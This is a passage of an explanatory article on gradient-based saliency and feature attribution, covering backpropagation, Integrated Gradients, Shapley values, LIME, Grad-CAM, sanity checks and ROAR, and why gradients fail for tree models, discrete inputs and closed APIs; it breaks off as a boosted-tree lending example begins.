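# Gradient Saliency and the Models It Does Not Reach: Trees, Pipelines, Graph Networks and Closed APIs

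## What gradient saliency computes and what it needs from a model

Gradient saliency is a family of methods for explaining a machine-learning model's individual predictions. The methods differentiate the model's output with respect to one input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and use the derivatives to score each part of that input. For a photograph, the scores form a heatmap called a saliency map, whose brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the output most. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the idea to large image classifiers, and other researchers have since applied it to text, tables and molecules.

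Gradient saliency is appealing partly because neural networks learn using derivatives, so the software that trains them can already compute everything a saliency map needs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give this as one of their reasons for concentrating on gradient methods in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. Useful derivatives aren't available for every model, however. Many lending models consist of decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps, and some companies sell predictions from neural networks without letting customers compute derivatives.

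### Models, features and attributions

For gradient saliency, a model is a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a single number. A classifier usually returns one score per class, so the person asking for an explanation picks a class and treats its score as the output. When Simonyan and colleagues generated images typical of a class, they used the raw class score rather than the probability computed from it, because the probability of "dog" can rise just because the score for "cat" has fallen.

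A feature is whatever is treated as one unit of the input, such as a pixel, a column of a table, a word or an atom. One feature may enter the model as several numbers. A colour pixel is three numbers, and a language network first turns each word into a vector of numbers, called its embedding. Researchers then have to decide how to combine the scores of those numbers into one score for the pixel or word. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that studies should report this decision, because attributions over pixels are not comparable with attributions over larger patches.

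An attribution is then a list of scores $a_1, \dots, a_d$ that measure how much each feature contributed to one prediction. Wang and colleagues point out that these scores are underdetermined. There are $d$ unknown scores and only one prediction to divide among them, so infinitely many lists would fit. Every method adds its own conditions to get a single list, so two methods may give different scores for the same prediction even when both are working correctly.

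An attribution also describes the model rather than the world. A high score for income in a lending model reflects the model's arithmetic and does not show that income causes people to repay. Sarpong and Commey warn that no standard attribution method supports such causal claims without strong extra assumptions.

### The gradient with respect to the input

The partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ changes a little and the other inputs stay fixed. If it equals 5.5, raising $x_i$ by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.055. The gradient of $f$ with respect to the input is the list of all $d$ partial derivatives.

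Readers who know neural networks are probably familiar with a different gradient, the one used in training. Training adjusts the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it computes, using the derivative of the prediction error with respect to each weight while the training examples stay fixed. Saliency instead keeps the trained weights fixed and differentiates the output with respect to the input. Backpropagation computes both gradients. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) shows in its overview of the algorithm that the backward pass that gives derivatives for the weights can also give them for the inputs.

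Backpropagation is the chain rule applied in an efficient order. Baydin and colleagues work through the function $y = \ln(x_1) + x_1 x_2 - \sin(x_2)$ at the point $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 5$. In the forward pass, the computer breaks the formula into elementary steps, evaluates them in order and stores each result. In the backward pass, it starts from the output and computes how sensitive $y$ is to each stored quantity. The table lists the steps in the order of the backward pass.

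| Quantity | Value from the forward pass | Sensitivity of $y$ to it | How the backward pass finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y = s - c$ | 11.652 | 1 | starting value |
| $s = a + b$ | 10.693 | 1 | $y$ rises one for one with $s$ |
| $c = \sin(x_2)$ | −0.959 | −1 | $y$ falls one for one as $c$ rises |
| $b = x_1 x_2$ | 10 | 1 | inherited from $s$ |
| $a = \ln(x_1)$ | 0.693 | 1 | inherited from $s$ |
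| $x_2$ | 5 | 1.716 | $1 \times x_1 + (-1) \times \cos 5 = 2 - 0.284$ |
| $x_1$ | 2 | 5.5 | $1 \times x_2 + 1 \times 1/x_1 = 5 + 0.5$ |

At each step, the algorithm multiplies the sensitivity accumulated so far by that step's derivative. When a quantity feeds into two later steps, as both $x_1$ and $x_2$ do here, the algorithm adds the two contributions. One sweep gives the derivative for every input.

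A neural network is a longer computation of the same kind. Most of its steps are multiplications by weights and additions, with simple non-linear functions between them. The most common of these functions is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\max(0, z)$. In the backward pass, ReLU leaves the sensitivity unchanged if $z$ was positive in the forward pass and sets it to zero if $z$ was negative.

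According to Baydin and colleagues, backpropagation computes the full gradient with less than six times the computation needed to evaluate the function once, and typically two to three times. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a multiple of about four to five. The multiple does not grow with the number of inputs, which *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) discusses as the cheap gradient principle. The obvious alternative, finite differences, changes each input slightly in turn and measures how the output changes. On a test function with 50 variables, Baydin and colleagues found that finite differences took almost 29 times the computation of one evaluation, while backpropagation took just under twice. Backpropagation is faster but needs more memory, because the backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, which the computer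 must either store or compute again.

### From a gradient to an attribution

Plain saliency takes the size of each derivative as the score:

$$a_i = \left| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

Simonyan and colleagues justify this by starting from a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight is a fair measure of its importance. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image it can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives. For a colour image, they took the largest of the three values at each pixel. For text, *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes taking the length of the gradient vector for each word's embedding. Experiments are needed to test whether the resulting maps reflect what a trained network computes, and some refinements of the basic method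 have done badly in them.

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The two formulas measure different things, which Bastings and Filippova call sensitivity and saliency. Suppose a lending model subtracts three points for every past default. For an applicant with no defaults, the derivative is still −3, because a default would lower the score by three points. The product is 0, because the applicant has no defaults to lower the score. In a linear model, the products across all features add up to the difference between the output for this input and the output for an input of all zeros.

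Outside linear models both formulas share a weakness, because they look at the function only in the immediate neighbourhood of $x$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

The output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the function is flat, so the derivative is 0, and plain saliency and gradient times input both give the feature a score of 0. But $x$ is the only feature, and the output rose from 0 to 1 as $x$ went from 0 to 2. This is called saturation, and it also happens in functions without a sharp corner. Sarpong and Commey use the smooth function $1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises by 0.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ but has a derivative of only 0.034 at $x = 1$. Bastings and Filippova note that gradients can get close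 to zero in a well-fitted function, so a model may be hardest to explain with gradients where it fits best.

When we say that the output "rose from 0", we are comparing the input with another input, the baseline $x'$, which stands for the absence of whatever the features express. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline for image networks and all-zero embeddings for text networks. Some methods average over a set of baselines, such as a sample of the training data.

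Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, Integrated Gradients (IG), collects derivatives all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, where the two earlier formulas use only the end point:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

IG averages the derivative for feature $i$ along the path from $x'$ to $x$, then multiplies that average by the change in feature $i$. In the saturation example with baseline 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average is ½ and the feature changes by 2, so its IG score is 1. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum. Four points are enough here, because the derivatives at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which also average ½.

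The score of 1 matches the rise in the output exactly, and this is no accident. IG satisfies completeness, the property that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Completeness holds because, on each small stretch of the path, the chain rule splits the change in the output into one term per feature. IG adds up each feature's terms, so the features together account for the whole change. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a strongly non-linear translation system. They advise developers to use completeness as a quick check, by comparing the total attribution with the change in the output and adding steps if the two differ.

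Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but how that sum is split among the features depends on the baseline and the path. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$. With baseline $(0, 0)$, IG gives each feature ½. With baseline $(1, 0)$, it gives the first feature 0 and the second feature 1, because only the second feature differs from the baseline. Both answers are right for their baselines, so an IG score with no stated baseline is close to meaningless. The same holds for most methods that compare one input with another.

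The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides the same total without any derivative. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in the set $S$ have their actual values and all other features have their baseline values. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

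where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The bracket is the effect of switching feature $i$ from its baseline value to its actual value when the features in $S$ have already made the switch. The fraction is the probability that exactly those features come before $i$ in a random order. So the Shapley value is the average effect of adding the feature, over all orders in which features can be added, and the values satisfy completeness as well.

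IG and the Shapley value can still disagree. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller number all along the path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each feature ½, because the output stays at 0 until both features have switched to their input values. They call a preference for either result somewhat subjective, and it is hard to see what in the model could settle it. Unlike IG, exact Shapley values need the output for all $2^d$ subsets of the features, which is over a million for 20 features. They also depend on how $v(S)$ is defined. For instance, averaging over likely values of the missing features gives different results from plugging in fixed ones.

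### What has to be true of the model

IG can rescue a feature from saturation, but it fails when the function changes only in jumps. Suppose we replace the ramp in the saturation example with a step, a function that is 0 below $x = 1$ and 1 from there on. The output still rises by 1 between baseline 0 and input 2, but the derivative is now 0 everywhere except at the step, where it does not exist. IG averages these zeros and gives the feature a score of 0, so completeness fails by the entire amount, and averaging over more points along the path does not help. Sundararajan and colleagues note in a footnote that their proof of completeness assumes a continuous function. Networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling meet this condition, but a decision tree does not because it is made of steps. The first requirement is therefore a non-zero derivative, at the input for plain saliency and along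 the path for IG, which also requires that the function have no jumps along that path.

The second requirement is that small changes to the input must be meaningful, because a derivative describes the effect of a small change. A pixel can be slightly brighter and an income slightly higher, but the word "loan" cannot change by one per cent, and two atoms in a molecule either share a bond or do not. Software can still return a derivative in such cases because the network works on numbers, but the derivative is taken with respect to a continuous stand-in for the real input.

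The molecule network that Sundararajan and colleagues studied, for example, receives each atom's type as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the place for carbon, oxygen or some other element. They used rows of zeros as the baseline, so the path of IG passes through molecules whose atoms are three tenths carbon and nothing else. The gradient at such a point is correct for the function the network computes, but it may or may not reflect the effect of replacing a carbon atom with an oxygen atom, since the training examples contained nothing in between. For text, the all-zero baseline has the same problem. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that an all-zero embedding is not a valid input to a text network, but defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Treating a discrete choice as a number that can vary continuously is called relaxation, and some methods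 do it deliberately.

The third requirement is that every step from the input to the output must pass the derivative on, because the backward pass multiplies the derivatives of successive steps. The derivative with respect to an input is a sum of products, with one factor for each step, and a single zero factor makes its product zero. If a lending system first sorts ages into brackets, the derivative with respect to age is zero, however smooth the network after that step is.

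Differentiation software gives no warning when this goes wrong. Baydin and colleagues explain that automatic differentiation ignores control flow. It differentiates the arithmetic that a program carried out, but not the tests that decided which arithmetic to carry out. For example, if a program returns 0.8 for incomes above 30,000 and 0.3 for all others, automatic differentiation gives a derivative of 0 with respect to income and no error message. A feature the model never uses would also have a derivative of 0, even though income alone determines the output here.

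Lastly, the user has to be able to run the backward pass, which requires access to the model's weights and the stored results of the forward pass. Bastings and Filippova state this condition explicitly for the methods they compare. Someone with only query access, who can send inputs to a service and read the outputs, does not meet it, even if the model is an ordinary differentiable network. Finite differences are a partial workaround. They need one extra query per feature, or 10,000 for a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels. They are also sensitive to step size. A step that is too large approximates the derivative poorly, and one that is too small makes rounding error large relative to the difference in outputs, especially if the service rounds its outputs before returning them.

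### Three obstacles

When a model fails one of these requirements, the user faces one of three obstacles, each of which needs a different remedy. Getting the model's weights solves only the last one.

| Obstacle | Where it arises |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or undefined | Boosted trees and random forests, and any pipeline in which a feature passes through a tree, a threshold or a rounding step |
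| The gradient exists only for a continuous stand-in for the real input | Graph networks with respect to edges and atom types, language models with respect to words, neural tabular models with respect to columns of categories |
| The gradient exists but the provider withholds it | Any neural network that outsiders reach only through a prediction or language API |

Many real systems face more than one of these three obstacles. A commercial language model takes discrete words as input and sits behind an interface that returns no derivatives. A lending score that adds the output of a tree model to that of a neural network has a gradient, but that gradient omits the trees' contribution. An image classifier with published weights faces none of the obstacles, which partly explains why most of the early work used images.

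The table also shows that graphs and boosted trees pose different problems for gradient saliency. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, observes that saliency maps are available for any differentiable model, and includes graph neural networks among the models to which researchers have applied them. For a graph, the difficulty is interpreting the derivative with respect to a bond that is either present or absent, whereas a boosted tree has no useful derivative to interpret.

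### Attribution without a gradient

Among attribution methods, only this family needs a derivative. Sarpong and Commey's comparison of the main families lists differentiability as an assumption of the gradient and path methods but not of the Shapley and perturbation methods. The Shapley formula above uses only the model's outputs, and fast algorithms can compute it exactly for tree models.

Perturbation methods change or remove parts of the input and record how the output changes. The simplest is occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used on image classifiers in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They covered one part of the picture at a time and measured how far the score for the class fell. For a sentence of $n$ words, this takes $n + 1$ evaluations. Occlusion can handle a step function because it makes a large change rather than an infinitesimal one, but it can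 miss redundant features. If the output is $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and both features equal 1, setting either one to 0 changes nothing, so both get a score of 0, whereas the Shapley value would give each of them ½.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes several features at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to treat the model as a black box. The procedure draws random subsets of the features that are present (words, say, or patches of an image), blanks out the rest, and asks the model for its output on each altered input. It then fits a simple surrogate $g$, usually a linear model with only a few non-zero coefficients, to imitate those outputs, and the coefficients are the attributions. Formally, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

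$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error of the imitation, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to altered inputs that remain close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated surrogates. The cost depends on how long the model takes to answer. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop in under three seconds, while one prediction of a large image network took around ten minutes.

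KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, keeps the regression from LIME and changes the weights. In the notation of Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, a subset $S$ of the $d$ features receives the weight

$$\mu(S) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d - |S|)}$$

With four features, each subset of one or three features has weight ¼ and each subset of two has weight ⅛. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, so the regression has to match the model exactly on the baseline and on the original input. Completeness therefore holds by construction. If the regression uses these weights and all $2^d$ subsets, its coefficients are the Shapley values. If it uses a manageable sample of subsets, the coefficients are estimates of the Shapley values and will differ slightly in a second run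 with different samples.

All of these methods query the model on unrealistic inputs, such as a photograph with a grey square in it or an applicant with one person's age and another's employment history. If the output falls, the cause may be the loss of an important feature, or it may be that the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to the Shapley value when they proposed IG. It also applies to IG, because the network wasn't trained on half-darkened photographs or fractions of a carbon atom either.

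## An image classifier with open weights

An image classifier whose weights anyone can download meets all four requirements for gradient saliency, so if its saliency map is misleading, the cause is not a missing gradient. Researchers have tested saliency heavily on these networks, and their results are useful for judging methods that don't use gradients.

### From a photograph to a map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. Suppose we want to know why VGG-16, a convolutional network with published weights, gives this photograph a high score for "tiger cat". A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing where the filter's pattern occurs.

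Software first shrinks the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 150,528 numbers. The forward pass turns them into one raw score $S_c$ for each of 1,000 classes. The backward pass starts from the "tiger cat" score alone and returns 150,528 derivatives. The method of Simonyan and colleagues keeps the largest of the three at each pixel:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k \in \{R, G, B\}} \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|$$

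"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" proposes that pixels with large saliency values should lie on the object, and tests this by turning its network's saliency maps into boxes around objects for the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. All five guesses were wrong for 46.4 per cent of images, against 29.9 per cent for the winner. Unlike the saliency method, the winner had learned from examples with the object locations marked. Some of the saliency method's errors came from misclassification, because the network's five best guesses left out the right class 17.7 per cent of the time.

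Maps of this kind look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivative fluctuates too quickly to be a good summary. They changed a photograph so slightly that people could not see the difference and the network went on classifying it correctly. The derivatives for a single pixel still swung widely along the way. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the resulting gradients:

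$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S_c(x + g_m)}{\partial x}, \qquad g_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked best, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference, so a map takes about 50 backward passes. Smilkov and colleagues compared maps by eye for 200 images and found the smoothed ones more coherent, but they acknowledged that the speckle might accurately reflect how the network decides, in which case smoothing would hide it. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining noise to samples outside the valid range, such as those where the added noise makes a white pixel brighter than white.

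Selvaraju and colleagues had a different complaint. Pixel-level maps for "cat" and for "dog" look nearly identical, so they do not show which animal supports which score. Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps respond to things like ears or stripes but still have a position in the picture. In VGG-16 each of these maps is a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the score over the $Z = 196$ cells of feature map $A^k$, which gives the map a weight, and then adds up the weighted maps:

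$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \Big)$$

Suppose one feature map responds to striped fur and has weight 0.5 for "tiger cat", and another responds to a dog's muzzle and has weight −0.2. A cell on the cat with activations 4 and 0 scores 2. A cell on the dog with activations 0 and 5 scores −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the map doesn't highlight the dog.

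Grad-CAM separates classes better but loses detail, because each cell of its map covers 16 by 16 pixels of the photograph. To recover the detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the stretched map by one from Guided Backpropagation, an older method that sets negative sensitivities to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. The product, Guided Grad-CAM, is sharp, but the altered backward pass no longer computes the gradient of the score.

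With VGG-16, the Grad-CAM box for the top guess was in the wrong place or on the wrong class in 56.5 per cent of images, compared with 61.1 per cent for the method of Simonyan and colleagues. This measures how well the maps locate objects. If a network recognised cats by the sofas they sit on, a map that showed this faithfully would highlight the sofa and score worse.

### Sensitivity and contribution

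The lending model that subtracted points for past defaults showed the difference between sensitivity and contribution. A feature's contribution is the part of the output it accounts for relative to a baseline. Simonyan and colleagues' map and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while gradient times input and IG measure contribution. In an example from Smilkov and colleagues, a classifier correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, and the image format encodes black as 0 and white as 1.

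Suppose the classifier is linear and gives each pixel in the ball's area a weight of −2, because darkness there favours "ball". Each ball pixel then has a sensitivity of size 2, so a saliency map shows the ball brightly. Gradient times input gives each of these pixels $0 \times (-2) = 0$, so the ball does not appear in the resulting map. This is correct for a black baseline, because the ball is also black. With a white baseline, each ball pixel contributes $(0 - 1) \times (-2) = 2$.

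In the opposite case, saturation, an input has a large contribution but zero sensitivity. Sensitivity is therefore the right measure for finding which small changes would move the score. To explain the score itself, a user needs contribution and a baseline that makes sense for the problem. Grad-CAM is closer to contribution because it multiplies activations by averaged derivatives, though it does this at an inner layer.

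Multiplying the gradient by the input also makes maps look sharper. Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of this sharpness may come from the photograph, because an edge in the photograph produces an edge in the product even if the gradient has none.

### Randomising the model

That worry applies to saliency maps in general. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some saliency maps are strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which draws the outlines in a photograph without using any model. The paper proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the model at all.

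For the parameter test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working towards the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. They also randomised single layers and left the rest intact. For the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one. Besides Inception v3, they used small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They compared the maps using rank correlations and standard measures of image similarity.

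The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the parameter test because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. IG and gradient times input gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomisation, and the correlation between the absolute scores stayed high, but the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image shows through whatever the gradient is. Grad-CAM's pass was also less clear than the summary suggests. On one measure of image similarity, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

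Two replies dispute what a failure means. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so good maps of a trained and an untrained network might both show the digit. They built tasks with more than one object per image. In one, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both halves for an untrained one. The evidence is mainly example maps, but it is enough to show that Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned.

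Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the checks are scored. A method that returned pure noise would score very well, because two noise images barely resemble each other, and raw gradients look a lot like noise. Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising the top of a network leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no set of upper layers can use it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. In an occlusion test, which compared the maps with the effect of blurring patches of the image, Guided Backpropagation beat the gradient, gradient times input and IG.

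Yona and Greenfeld's objection applies even to the last stage of the parameter test, where no learned parameters remain, because an untrained convolutional network already responds to edges and shapes. The point about intact lower layers does not apply at that stage. Neither reply defends methods that ignore the model, but the replies do undermine the use of the tests to rank methods, since a method can pass by being noisy or fail because the task was too simple.

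The parameter test is still in regular use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a standard metric, along with a revision that averages over noisy copies of the input. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, an image transformer designed to score each patch of the picture. HiT's maps changed a great deal under randomisation, which the paper takes as a sign that they show what the model uses. That inference is too strong, given Binder and colleagues' result on noise.

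### Removing pixels and retraining

Another way to test a map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and see how far accuracy falls. The earlier objection applies here too, since the altered images are unlike the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters. When they greyed out a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, fell from 76.68 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. After retraining on images damaged in the same way, it reached 63.53 per cent. So most of the drop occurred because the model had not been trained on such images, rather than because information was lost.

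Hooker and colleagues' benchmark, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), ranks the pixels of every training and test image with a saliency method, replaces the top fraction with the average colour, trains a network from scratch and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy means the method found pixels that were harder to do without. They trained five networks for each setting. The table gives their ImageNet results with 90 per cent of the pixels removed.

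| Method that ranked the pixels | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 63.53 |
| Edge filter (no model) | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 66.75 |
| IG | 68.20 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 |

The gradient and IG both did worse than chance. The ranking used signed values, so pixels with large negative derivatives came last, whereas Simonyan and colleagues' map uses absolute values. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which gives the same order as taking absolute values, the three basic methods did slightly better than chance. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. On Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs, removing the 90 per cent of pixels that it ranked highest lowered accuracy only from 66.65 to 65.02 per cent, while random removal lowered it to 38.12 per cent. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy gradient before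 averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients, did far better than everything else.

Their lead may be partly due to the shape of the regions they erase. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of erasing half of each image in another set of bird photographs, neither of which used a model to choose the pixels. After retraining, accuracy was 70.99 per cent when they erased scattered random pixels and 28.15 per cent when they erased a single random rectangle. They then blurred the maps of various saliency methods. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Hooker and colleagues had already noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects while other methods removed scattered pixels. It is unclear how much of their lead this explains.

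The same bias probably favors Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth by design. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that Grad-CAM slightly outperformed the paper's own method on ROAR, and that smoothing that method's maps removed the difference. A more basic limitation is that ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used.

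Deletion tests without retraining need less computation but have other problems besides unfamiliar inputs. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined several on a small image classifier and found that the scores depended on details such as whether a deleted pixel was replaced with the average colour or a random one. Different metrics did not seem to measure the same property. Chaszczewicz concludes from this line of work that no existing test can certify a saliency method independently of the task.

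### Language models with open weights

The same backward pass works for Llama, Qwen and other language models with published weights, starting from the score of a possible next token instead of a class score. The derivative is with respect to the embeddings, so the caveat about continuous stand-ins applies. Text generation adds a complication because each new token depends on those already written, so part of the prompt's influence on an answer passes through the intermediate tokens.

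*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deals with this by linking the attributions of successive tokens into a graph. On two question-answering datasets, with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, the graph improved on the underlying attribution method in all 40 comparisons, by 11 per cent on average. The comparisons again used a perturbation test.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces Grad-ELLM, a descendant of Grad-CAM that combines weights derived from gradients with the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The paper also finds a flaw in a type of faithfulness score that uses a token's attribution to set its probability of being kept. A method that assigns larger attributions on average keeps more of the text, so it can look more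 faithful without ranking the tokens any better. The result depends partly on what the deletion leaves behind, as it does with blurred maps in ROAR.

*ICE* (2026) tested gradient and attention attributions on seven language models and in several languages, and found that the results depend on the model, the language and how the experimenter deletes words. For French text on LFM2, the gradient scored 73.4 per cent and attention 59.6 per cent. For German text on Qwen, attention scored slightly higher than the gradient, at 82.7 against 80.4 per cent. A recommendation based on one model may not hold for another. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, preferred IG to attention and KernelSHAP for a small sentiment classifier, but judged the methods by inspection, much as Smilkov and colleagues did in 2017.

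### What gradient access buys

The most obvious benefit of open weights is that one backward pass replaces the 150,528 extra queries that finite differences would need for the photograph of the dog and cat. Someone with the weights can also differentiate with respect to inner layers, as Grad-CAM does, and can randomise the network to check whether a map changes. ROAR also requires the training data, which providers of open weights often do not release.

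Recent work on language models suggests that the gradient is worth more as a tool for searching than as a finished explanation. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, attribute a model's output to internal parts such as attention heads and neurons. They start from a pair of prompts, a base prompt $b$ and a variant $s$ that calls for a different answer. Gradient times input then scores a part $H$ by

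$$s_H = \big(h(b) - h(s)\big) \, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial H}\bigg|_{x = b}$$

where $h(b)$ and $h(s)$ are the part's values for the two prompts and $\ell$ is the model's preference for the base answer over the variant's answer. The variant serves as the baseline, and unlike a black image or an all-zero embedding it is an input the model could actually receive.

To test such scores, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark keeps the highest-ranked parts as they are and gives all the others their values from the variant prompt. A ranking is good if keeping only a few parts preserves the model's preference. Arora and colleagues' method learns the ranking by running this kind of replacement thousands of times and adjusting the scores by gradient descent. They prove that the first gradient of this training is a version of gradient times input, and that a single training step gives, on average,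 a version of IG. After full training, the method significantly outperformed gradient times input, IG and AttnLRP (a modified backward pass for transformers) on this benchmark, with models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

However, the learned ranking is only as good as its objective, which a person still has to choose, just as a person chooses the baseline for IG. Access to the weights doesn't determine whether the user needs sensitivity or contribution. The impossibility theorems about methods such as IG also apply even to someone who can compute every derivative exactly.

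## A gradient-boosted tree model for loan applicants

If a lender's credit model consists of decision trees, its gradient is zero for practically every applicant, even when the lender knows every number in the model.

### How boosted trees score an applicant

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no tests. Each test checks whether one feature exceeds a fixed threshold, such as an income of 50 (in thousands), and the answer determines which test comes next. The last answer leads to a leaf, which holds the number that the tree outputs. A gradient-boosted model adds up the outputs of many trees. Training builds them one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the error that the earlier ones left. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a model of mortality risk with 6,765 trees, each at most four tests deep.

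In gradient boosting, "gradient" refers to the derivative of the error, which is used during training to determine what the next tree should correct. Saliency uses a different derivative.

Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, write a tree as a sum over its leaves:

$$h(x) = \sum_{l} v_l \prod_{e \in P_l} R_e(x)$$

Here $v_l$ is the number in leaf $l$, $P_l$ is the path to that leaf, and $R_e(x)$ is 1 if the input meets condition $e$ on the path and 0 if it does not. Every $R_e$ is a step function, so the tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold. Its derivative is zero between thresholds and undefined at them. Adding trees adds more steps, so with thousands of trees a plot of the score against income may look smooth, but its derivative is still zero almost everywhere.

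A very small lending model is enough to show the consequences. It uses income and the debt ratio, the share of income that goes on debt payments:

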